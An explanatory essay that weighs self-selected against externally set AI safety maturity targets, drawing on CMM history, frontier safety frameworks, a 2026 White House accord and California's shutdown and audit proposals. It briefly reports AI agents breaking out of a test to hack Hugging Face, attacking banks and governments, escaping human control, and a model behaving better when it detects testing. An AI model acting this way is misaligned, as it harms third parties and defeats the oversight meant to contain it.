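# Who should set AI developers' safety maturity targets: the developers or an outside body?

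## What a safety maturity target is and who can set it

A safety maturity target is the level an AI developer aims to reach on a graded scale of safety practice. The scale might cover how a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind tests its models before release, how it protects them from theft, or how it responds when something goes wrong. Each higher level describes a more established and reliable way of doing that work.

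A developer can choose its own level (a self-selected target), or an outside body such as a legislature, regulator, standards body or large customer can set it (an externally set target). An externally set target is usually a floor, a minimum that developers may exceed. People who work on AI governance disagree about which arrangement is better. Grading organisations in this way is much older than that disagreement, and it began with a customer who wanted to know which suppliers to trust.

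### Where maturity models come from

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense's software costs were growing by about 12% a year, and many software projects ran late and far over budget. In November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the department sponsors, began work on a method for judging whether a contractor could deliver. Watts Humphrey's *Characterizing the Software Process* (1987) sorted software organisations into five levels and reported early trials on some 35 projects in ten organisations. That scheme grew into the Capability Maturity Model, or CMM. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) defines the maturity of a process as the extent to which it is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". A maturity model is a graded scale built on that idea,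 with stated requirements for each level.

At level 1, the lowest level of the CMM, success depends on particular people and is lost when they leave. Humphrey's test for this level was to watch an organisation in a crisis. If the staff drop their procedures and go back to merely coding and testing, the organisation is probably at level 1, whatever its manuals contain. He reasoned that staff must keep to an appropriate procedure even in a crisis, and that an inappropriate one should not exist.

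The CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), also has five main levels. Some names refer to different levels in the two models, so it is safer to identify levels by number. For example, "managed" means level 4 in the CMM and level 2 in CMMI. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance* also lists a level 0, for work that may or may not get done.

The table below applies the five levels to incident response, which means noticing, containing and learning from a failure, such as a model helping a user plan an attack. The middle column condenses the CMMI Institute's wording, and the right-hand column describes an imaginary developer. The table departs slightly from CMMI, which applies the five levels to whole organisations and grades a single area of practice only from 0 to 3.

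| Level | CMMI description, condensed | Incident response at an imaginary AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Unpredictable and reactive; work gets done, often late | An engineer spots the problem and messages whoever is awake. They fix it eventually, and nobody writes down how. |
| 2. Managed | Each project plans, measures and controls its work | Each product team has an on-call rota, written steps and a log. Two teams may handle the same kind of incident quite differently. |
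| 3. Defined | Organisation-wide standards guide all projects | One company procedure fixes the grades of severity, who may switch a model off and whom to notify. Teams adapt it, train on it and keep to it under pressure. |
| 4. Quantitatively managed | Data-driven, with numerical objectives | The company tracks the time from first sign to containment and the share of incidents that outsiders found first. It sets limits for both and acts when it exceeds them. |
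| 5. Optimizing | Continuous improvement; able to adapt to change | The company traces each incident to its cause, changes how it trains or releases models so that the cause does not recur, and trials new ways of detecting trouble. |

A level 1 developer may still handle a given incident very well. Paulk and colleagues similarly note that level 1 software organisations frequently build products that work, but these organisations have little basis for expecting the same result next time.

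### Maturity, capability and risk

AI developers' published safety plans mostly grade the capabilities of models rather than the maturity of the developer's processes. These plans, called safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests its models for and what safeguards it will then apply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and several companies began to publish frameworks voluntarily from September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish one, and four more joined them later. The December 2025 edition of METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve companies that have done so. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and call for new safeguards. Eight state conditions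 under which the company would halt development.

So there are two sorts of "level" in circulation, and it is easy to mix them up. Process maturity is a property of the organisation. A dangerous capability is a property of the model: whether it could, say, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI's thresholds for such capabilities bear the names "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". A high grade on those scales is bad news, while a high maturity level is good news. (It does not help that "capability" in the CMM has nothing to do with AI models. There it means the range of results that one can expect from an organisation's way of working.)

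Neither grade measures the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose one developer has a powerful model that would help 200 people a year do serious harm if it had no safeguards. Its processes are at level 4, and careful measurement shows that its safeguards stop about 95% of these attempts, so about ten get through. A second developer has improvised processes and has not measured how well its safeguards work, but its model is weak and would help at most two people a year even without them. The first developer's remaining risk is at least five times as large, even though its processes are more mature.

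The maturity scale is working as it should in this example. Humphrey borrowed from manufacturing the idea of statistical control, under which work repeated in roughly the same way gives roughly the same result, and that result can be consistently inadequate. Paulk and colleagues caution that the CMM does not guarantee successful products. Because of its maturity, the first developer has a fairly good idea that the number is ten and has the means to reduce it deliberately.

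A minimum maturity level does not cap risk, so a body that wants a cap has to decide separately how much remaining risk is acceptable. A model's danger can still be a good reason to demand more of the processes around it. In safety frameworks, developers already commit to protecting their models against more sophisticated thieves as the models' capabilities grow more worrying.

### Current level and target level

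An organisation's target level is the maturity level it is meant to reach, and the gap between its current level and that target is the work it still has to do. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) presents maturity models as a way to determine an organisation's current state and help plan its development.

The target need not be the top of the scale, and for most processes it probably should not be. Climbing the scale is slow and expensive. Paulk and colleagues estimate that moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and that each later step usually takes around two more. Humphrey thought the cost of gathering data was the greatest potential problem at level 4. *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (Vakkuri, Jantunen and colleagues, 2021) favours a maturity model for AI, but reports complaints that an earlier CMMI produced processes too heavy for organisations to handle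 and that smaller firms struggled to find the resources for it. Evidence about the top levels was also thin for some time. In 1993 too few organisations were at levels 4 and 5 to generalise from, and the CMM's designers described those levels partly by analogy with other industries.

The CMMI Institute advises organisations to work on a manageable number of practice areas at a time and to base their goals on their business objectives. That is sensible advice for a firm whose late software mainly hurts the firm and its customers. Much of the disagreement is about whether business objectives are also the right guide for incident response at an AI developer.

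The most detailed treatment here for AI developers is *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which examines how an outside reviewer could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The commitments in these frameworks are often vague, so someone first has to turn them into things a reviewer can observe. One way is to use a process maturity framework. The developer, or a professional services firm it hires, lists the processes each commitment requires, describes what is expected of each process at each of five levels, and sets a target level. The reviewer then works out the current level from documents, interviews and anything else the company makes available. If the process has reached its target, the company counts as compliant with the commitment behind it.

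The paper's generic five-level scale comes from the IIA's *Selecting, Using, and Creating Maturity Models* (2013). The worked example applies it to a company's commitment to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capability thresholds. At level 1, "reactive", the company does little or no forecasting. At level 2, it describes its forecasting process, repeats it regularly, and gives the results some weight in decisions. At level 3, "defined and managed", it describes the process fully and follows it consistently, and management fully builds the forecasts into its decisions on preparedness. At level 4, the company also tracks its accuracy and regularly draws on outside feedback. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction, and a reviewer can recalculate its accuracy scores.

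Citing the IIA, Homewood and colleagues write that the target is often the third level, since not every process needs to run at the highest one. In their example, a company at level 3 makes its forecasts reliably and acts on them. That achieves most of the commitment's purpose, and superforecaster accuracy about AI capabilities may be unattainable however much the company spends.

Reaching the target doesn't show that a company is doing enough about the risk, though, because a company with a level 3 process can reliably carry out a weak commitment. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is whether a company does what its framework commits it to, from adequacy, which is whether the framework and its implementation are enough to deal with the risk.

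The paper also does not end up recommending the maturity version. It offers companies three packages, from "minimalist" to "comprehensive", and the two more demanding ones rely on a control framework. This is closer to a checklist, with the reviewer testing whether particular measures are in place, such as an escalation procedure for the engineer on call. According to the paper, a process maturity framework is costly and tends to favour process improvement where a single fix would do. Even with a checklist, somebody has to decide how many measures to include, so the question of who sets the target remains.

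### Four questions inside one

Asking who sets the target involves four questions: who writes the scale, who picks the level, who checks whether developers meet it, and who enforces it.

Whoever writes the scale decides how hard each level is to reach. If level 3 requires only a written procedure, setting it as the target demands little of the developer. Checking can mean self-attestation, in which the developer states that it has reached the level, or independent verification by an outside body with access to non-public evidence. Humphrey wrote in 1987 that few people report reliably on their own performance. Under the CMM, a trained team had the organisation fill in a questionnaire, looked for answers that needed following up, then visited the site to interview staff and read documents before reaching a judgement. Enforcement is whatever happens when a developer falls short, which may be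 a fine, a lost contract, a delayed release or nothing.

Different parties can hold these four jobs, and in practice they do.

| Arrangement | Who writes the scale | Who picks the level | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software firm uses the CMM to improve itself | Software Engineering Institute | The firm | A trained team, working with the firm | The firm's own management |
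| A government buyer uses the CMM to choose a contractor | Software Engineering Institute | The buyer | A trained team, working as auditors | The buyer, through the contract or the fee |
| An AI developer commissions a compliance review with a process maturity framework | The developer, or a firm it hires | The developer, or a firm it hires | An outside reviewer | The developer |

The first two rows use the same scale but otherwise differ, and people behaved differently as a result. Paulk and colleagues describe the internal assessments as open and collaborative, with staff encouraged to raise problems. The buyers' evaluations had money at stake and depended on a documented audit trail. Training for one type of review did not prepare a team for the other.

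In the third row, an outsider does one of the four jobs. Homewood and colleagues consider several responses when the reviewer finds a failure, from delaying nothing to delaying certain actions until the company complies in every area. Under a voluntary review, the company chooses among them. The company also picks and pays the reviewer, who therefore has a reason to keep it happy. A company can thus have a "third-party review" and still set its target entirely by itself.

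Other mixtures are possible. A law can require developers to publish a framework and comply with it but let them define the thresholds, as California's Senate Bill 53 does in the passage that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces. A legislature could also require at least level 3 on a standards body's scale, then accept each developer's own statement that it has reached that level. That outside minimum might constrain a developer less than a target it chose for itself and let an outsider check.

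## The case for letting developers choose their own targets

Supporters of self-selected targets believe that whoever builds a model should be responsible for making it safe. In September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed a statement at the White House that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Supporters argue that developers know their own systems best, that those systems differ too much for one level to suit them all, and that the science is too young for anyone to fix a standard. They add that different approaches may teach the industry more than a single one would, and that staff may keep to a target more faithfully when their own company chose it.

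### The White House accord of September 2026

Press reports use two names for the statement. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's new term for AI. He signed an order on the same day, 29 September, telling federal agencies to use it.) Trump signed the accord alongside leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is voluntary, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four points at length:

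1. Each company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
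4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The line about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

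None of the four points sets a level, so each company decides how much monitoring is enough. It also hires its own auditor, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company. If the company plans to check a model for signs of hacking once a week, the auditor can confirm that the weekly check happens without asking whether once a week is often enough.

The companies have since agreed to some dates. On 3 December 2026 they met members of the administration's AI task force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December. They also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the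 same day. The targets will remain self-selected if each company writes its own standards, but a common set would be closer to an industry-wide minimum. The accord commits the six companies to meeting regularly to work on shared standards.

Nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It also cites a critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. The signatories reply that the accord is a beginning. Its text allows that turning the four points into law may make sense over time, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Voluntary promises can also gain some legal weight without a new statute. Arnold & Porter note that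 they can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified support. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing the most advanced AI remain unanswered. How long any self-selected target will last is a serious question, because a company can usually drop a target it adopted voluntarily.

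### Developers know their own systems best

Trump told reporters that AI models are very complex and very hard for someone else to get into. This is a good point, because a developer has the training data, the results of failed experiments, the usage logs and unreleased versions of its models. If its engineers discover that a filter for questions about weapons works well in English but poorly in Welsh, they can raise their target for testing in other languages that same week. An outsider who tests only the finished product may never think to try Welsh.

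A developer's knowledge justifies letting it choose its own target only if that knowledge reaches the people who set the target and they act on it. That doesn't always happen. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The accord also requires every signatory to bring in an external auditor, which implies that outsiders can learn quite a lot. A defender of self-selection can answer that judging whether one company's controls work takes less knowledge than setting a target level for six companies at once. Whether a regulator could ever know enough to set that level is a separate question.

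A harder objection is that developers can know their systems well without knowing how much risk other people should accept from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, largely concedes this. Its report on thresholds for extreme risks describes how developers decide when a model needs more safeguards and when it is safe enough to release, but the Forum writes that the final decision on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires "inclusive public discourse" and "appropriate governance structures".

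Even if the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, there is a case for letting the developer pick the maturity level. Suppose a legislature decides that a model may help at most ten people a year to do serious harm. Whether meeting that limit takes level 3 or level 4 monitoring is then an engineering question, which the developer is probably best placed to answer. But this argument assumes that someone else has already set the limit. At present, developers mostly set it themselves, through the thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

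### One level does not suit every system

Developers protect their models in different ways, sometimes for good reasons. In a companion report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum contrasts models that people use through the developer's servers with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that runs the servers can watch for misuse and block an account. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can do neither, so "time from first sign to containment" is a poor measure of its incident response. That developer would do better to spend the effort on testing before release. Safeguards can also partly substitute for one another. A model that more reliably refuses dangerous requests might need fewer restrictions on who may use it.

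Developers' thresholds differ too, partly because they compare their models with different things. The Frontier Model Forum's report on thresholds found that Anthropic was then assessing a model's risk, before safeguards were added, against a fixed 2023 baseline. Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible, meaning harms that people could not already cause with existing tools, including other companies' models. Microsoft and Amazon also looked at how much a model added to what was already available.

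The choice of baseline can change whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a would-be attacker using the tools of 2023 had a 1% chance of making a certain weapon, that models already on the market have raised this to 3%, and that a new model would raise it to 3.5%. The increase is 2.5 percentage points from 2023 but half a point from today. A developer that allows an increase of at most one point would release the model if it measured from today, but not if it measured from 2023.

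According to the Forum, a fixed baseline can handicap a careful developer when others continue with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. A moving baseline permits what the Forum calls "risk creep". In the example, six new models in a row could each add half a percentage point, raising the attacker's chance from 3% to 6% without any developer crossing its own limit.

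This variety supports self-selection only if it reflects what safety requires in each case, and some of it doesn't. The Forum gives several reasons why safeguards differ, including how a model reaches its users, the abilities of likely attackers, technical constraints, the developer's resources and the amount of remaining risk the developer is aiming for. But a developer's lack of money doesn't make its model less dangerous. And the amount of remaining risk to aim for is largely what's in dispute, so a developer's choice of it is hardly a reason to let the developer decide.

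Another answer to the argument from variety is that an outside body could set the level and leave the methods to the developer. For example, "One company-wide procedure that staff follow under pressure" makes sense for both open-weight models and models on a server. Supporters of self-selection can reply that wording broad enough to fit everyone still needs interpreting for each system, and whoever interprets it strongly influences how demanding it is. I think this is a fair warning about vague floors but a weaker argument against having a floor. The Forum itself writes that the question of baselines would benefit from "harmonized practices and approaches across industry".

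### The science is young, and experiments teach

Nuclear engineers can often estimate the chance of an accident from records of how often components have failed. AI developers have few such records. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their estimates of extreme risk are mostly qualitative, and any numbers often come from consulting experts.

Even a developer testing its own models can struggle to interpret the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post reviewing the company's experience with its safety framework, gives biological weapons as an example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models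 are also available by the time such a study finishes.

Safeguards are just as unsettled. Unlearning, for example, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a modest amount of retraining may restore it. If a legislature had required unlearning as soon as it looked promising, every developer might now be spending money on a safeguard that a determined user can undo.

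Developers who choose their own targets can try different approaches and copy what works. Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These automated filters check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since adopted similar filters against biological weapons.

Such experiments produce knowledge only if companies publish enough for others to compare results and somebody can tell which approach did better. The second condition is difficult to meet when disasters are rare. If one set of safeguards leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves 0.1%, the weaker set has about a 90% chance of a clean record over ten years, and the stronger set about 99%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence about which set to copy. Developers have to learn from tests and near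 misses instead, and a company may not want to publicise either.

The argument from immaturity applies to developers as well, because if nobody can say what level of testing is enough, a company doesn't know that its own target is enough. A better version of the argument compares the consequences of mistakes. A company can correct its target quickly, and a mistake in that target initially misdirects only that company, while a mistaken law misdirects every company until the legislature revises it. This argument assumes that one company's mistake stays small, so it is much weaker for harms that a single model could cause on a national scale. The freedom to revise a target quickly also lets a company lower it.

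An outside body might avoid part of the problem by regulating only processes. It could require a developer to test for biological risks on a schedule, record the results and act on them, without specifying which tests to use. Defenders of self-selection would correctly object that a company can follow such a process perfectly while running useless tests. However, maturity levels have this weakness whoever sets them.

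### People keep to targets they chose

The main evidence for this claim is Anthropic's account of itself. In September 2023, the company published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter sets for more capable models. Anthropic chose these levels itself, as a developer would choose its own maturity targets, although ASLs are not maturity levels.

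Restating its reasoning in February 2026, Anthropic said it had hoped the policy would act as "an internal forcing function". Staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and a large and growing organisation would see that they mattered. Anthropic also hoped to start "a race to the top", in which other developers would introduce similar policies and compete to improve them. Those policies might later become industry standards or inform laws. Finally, it hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company.

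Anthropic reports success on the first two hopes. It developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, which is mainly meant to keep people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 announcement. The other two hopes were less well met. Ambiguous test results weakened Anthropic's case to outsiders, and governments moved slowly.

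This is decent evidence that a written target can change what a company does, although Anthropic is judging its own success. It doesn't show that choosing the target made the difference, because Anthropic offers no evidence that its staff would have worked less hard on the same safeguards if a law had required them.

A race to the top is just as hard to demonstrate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may well have followed Anthropic's example, but METR was promoting the same idea in 2023, and many other companies published frameworks after the Seoul pledge. Companies can also copy the format of a safety framework without copying how strict it is. For a race to continue, rivals need some reason to match a more demanding target, such as customers or staff who care about it.

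Critics of self-selection can also point out that a company's own targets push it least when pressure is most needed, because it can rewrite a target that has become expensive to meet. In February 2026 Anthropic restructured its own policy, and some of its new goals are public but nonbinding. Anthropic argues that a target must be achievable to guide anyone. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. This is a reasonable defence for dropping a target that no company could reach alone, but a poor one for dropping a target that is merely expensive, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which kind has been dropped.

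Anthropic also counts it as a success that California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. It says its policy set out to encourage such frameworks, so its case for choosing its own targets included a role for governments from the beginning.

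## The case for minimum levels set from outside

Supporters of outside minimums want a public body to set the lowest acceptable level of safety practice and leave developers free to aim higher. They think it isn't enough for governments to encourage companies to publish frameworks. They argue that AI failures harm people who had no say in the matter, that nobody should both set and grade their own standard, and that a company can lower its own target once it becomes expensive. They also believe the public is entitled to decide how much risk it carries. This last argument is about who has the right to choose, so it would hold even if every company chose well.

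### The harm falls on people who had no say

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, which had no part in deciding how well OpenAI contained its models. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, AI agents have also attacked governments, banks and other private companies. A bank's customers face that risk even if they don't use ChatGPT.

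A developer that settles for level 2 containment when it could have reached level 3 saves money, while people outside the company carry part of the extra risk. They may recover some of their losses later. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks. But even full compensation would come after the damage.

The premise supports a rule made on everyone's behalf, but it doesn't give each person a veto. Almost everything people do puts strangers at some risk, and nobody could run a company that needed the consent of everyone it might harm. Drivers, for example, don't need permission from each pedestrian, but they have to follow speed limits set by someone else.

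### Nobody should set and grade their own standard

In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' reactions, governor-elect Xavier Becerra says that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Cofone argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) that AI companies also increasingly set the standards for their own systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the company or by an assessor it picked. "Entirely" is a little strong, because a US government centre also evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers.

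Supporters often cite drug regulation. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. Because the companies still run the trials themselves, the comparison better supports having an outside body set the standard than taking all testing away from developers.

Hiring an outside assessor solves only part of the problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that developers keep working with them. Even an independent auditor, like those the White House accord calls for, checks a company only against the level it chose.

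### A chosen level can come down when it costs money

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human control. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed and hosts the letter. The signatories ask Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also want compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states can exceed.

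The letter welcomes companies' recent promises of transparency but objects that voluntary promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A company that promised level 4 monitoring in a good year can settle for level 3 when a rival pulls ahead, and nobody outside can stop it. The letter asserts that experience has proven companies untrustworthy "time and again" but doesn't discuss the cases, so it will mostly persuade people who already agree. It also doesn't propose a level or name the agency that would choose one.

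Governments lower their standards too. Hatheway writes that the Trump administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety frameworks. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after fierce industry opposition. An outside minimum is still somewhat harder to weaken than a company's own policy, because a legislature has to debate and vote on changes to a statute in public, whereas a company can rewrite its policy at a private meeting. An executive order offers much less protection, because the next president can revoke it.

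### The public is entitled to decide

A company building a dam above a town could hire excellent engineers and choose exactly the strength that the townspeople would have voted for. The townspeople would be as safe as they wanted to be, but they still couldn't require the company to explain its choice or strengthen the dam next year, and they couldn't replace the people who decided. Under the first three premises, they would have little to complain about, since nobody chose badly. They could still question the decision's legitimacy, meaning whether the people who made it had the right to decide for everyone else.

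Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. Hatheway treats this as an attempt to be responsible, but it also reminded her that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. In her view, a safety regime "is not a safety regime" if it depends on which chief executive is in charge.

This argument's great strength is that it holds even if companies produce better evidence that they are careful. It also restricts who may set the minimum. A large customer or an insurer could stop companies from grading themselves, but the public elected neither. Hatheway likewise thinks a federal review staffed by intelligence agencies and influenced by the technology companies would be no improvement.

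Legitimacy also doesn't guarantee a minimum, because the public may decide to leave the level to the companies. California's elected legislature has largely done so. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the state's current law lets developers design their own risk management, partly because they hold much of the expertise. The public can still change its mind, but it needs the other three premises to explain why it should. It is also unclear which public should decide. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, sees a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, for American states to protect their citizens if Congress doesn't act. But a model built in San Francisco can also harm people in Lagos, who have no vote in California.

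### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 September, two years after his veto, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations that included measures from the bill he had rejected, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In response, California's Government Operations Agency prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page plan, which Newsom presented in Washington on 18 November as a template for federal rules.

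*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports a panel's main recommendation, that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". These standards would cover safety, security and transparency, and would apply during a model's training and development as well as after its release. The panel addressed only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. It left out discrimination, job losses and harm to children.

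Sources differ on which companies the baseline would bind. The governor's office writes of "all AI companies", whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a summary by Anadolu Agency, refers to major developers of advanced models. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, praises the report for treating heavy spending on AI research as enough to make a company a "large frontier developer", whatever its revenue. This supports the narrower reading.

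Licensed auditors, which the report calls independent verification organisations, would do the testing. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would give them considerable influence over how strict the standards are in practice. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or expertise. The panel also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers, which would relieve the pressure that Saurous described. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who admires the report, notes that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors.

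The emergency shutdown power would let officials order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. According to CalMatters, the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain the problem themselves. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

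Very little of this is law yet.

| Recommendation | California law in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state sets baseline standards | Large developers publish safety frameworks that they write themselves |
| Licensed auditors test models at every stage | Newsom has signed bills creating a framework for verification organisations (SB 813) and a register of auditors (AB 1405), but testing remains voluntary |
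| The state can order an emergency shutdown | No such power |
| Developers report critical incidents within 48 hours | They have 15 days |
| The state can cap the use of AI to design its own successors | No such power |

The legislature can take up new bills from 7 December, and Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. Tam, in *United States*, counts several bipartisan proposals in Congress for compulsory audits and shutdown mechanisms, none of which has passed. Their chances may improve. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda of the new Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers.

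### A floor, a uniform level and a licence

Critics of minimum levels often argue against a uniform level or a licence instead. A minimum can be higher for companies with more dangerous models, whereas a uniform level is the same for every developer, whatever its models can do. A developer that needs a licence can't release a model until an authority has approved it.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom complained that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them (Governor of California, 2024). This would be a fair objection to requiring level 4 monitoring of a model that only sorts email. It is much weaker against minimum levels that stay low for harmless uses and rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

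Licences raise a different worry, which is that companies may not know how to get approval. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues in *What Should Be Done* that this happened in the United States in 2026, when a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme became a licensing regime in practice. The administration had withdrawn public access to an Anthropic model called Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be restricted at the government's request. According to Ball, nobody, including the administration, knew what the requirements were, and he expected approval to be refused until somebody wrote a standard. A published minimum level avoids this problem because companies can read the requirements in advance.

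Some supporters want both a published standard and a compulsory audit before each release. They argue that a developer that sees the risk from its own model rising may not dare to hold it back while competitors release theirs. Disclosure laws don't remove that pressure, since a company could disclose everything the law requires and still release a model that its own safety team considers dangerous. These supporters would let a regulator block any model that failed an independent audit. The developer would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a stated limit, and would have to delay the release if the evidence were weak.

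This puts the burden of proof on the company best able to produce the evidence. But someone still has to decide which harms, at what probability, should block a release. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. An audit before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test. California's plan to check models throughout training and development is better suited to that kind of incident.

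### A floor might become a ceiling, or crush small developers

A legal minimum may discourage developers from exceeding it. Once the law requires level 3, an engineer who asks for the budget to reach level 4 may hear that the company already complies. Suppose the developer with the most dangerous model is at level 4 and two rivals with weaker models are at level 2. A minimum of level 3 would bring the rivals up, but total risk could rise if the first developer dropped to level 3.

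Supporters can reply that a leader willing to relax could do so today without a floor, and its rivals would remain at level 2. A higher floor for the most capable models would also keep the leader at level 4 in this example. The objection is therefore strongest against a single, rarely changed floor for everyone. It also applies between governments, since a federal law that cancelled stricter state rules would make the federal minimum a maximum for the states. The September letter asks Congress not to pass such a law, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom wants Washington to adopt his plan or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

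Small developers have a more immediate worry, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't shrink with the company. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion a year on AI, but half the budget of a start-up with $4 million. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that critics of SB 1047 feared it would stifle innovation and squash open-source AI. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that concentrate the industry. Large companies might welcome expensive rules that keep new competitors out.

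Minimum levels could apply only to developers that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research. This would cover perhaps a dozen developers and exempt start-ups and universities. But a smaller company may eventually produce a dangerous model, because it can copy the abilities of a leading model or build on one that its developer has released for download. A law could therefore also cover any developer whose model shows a specified dangerous capability, although some small companies would then have to test for it.

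## Positions in between: required frameworks, outside verifiers and private standards

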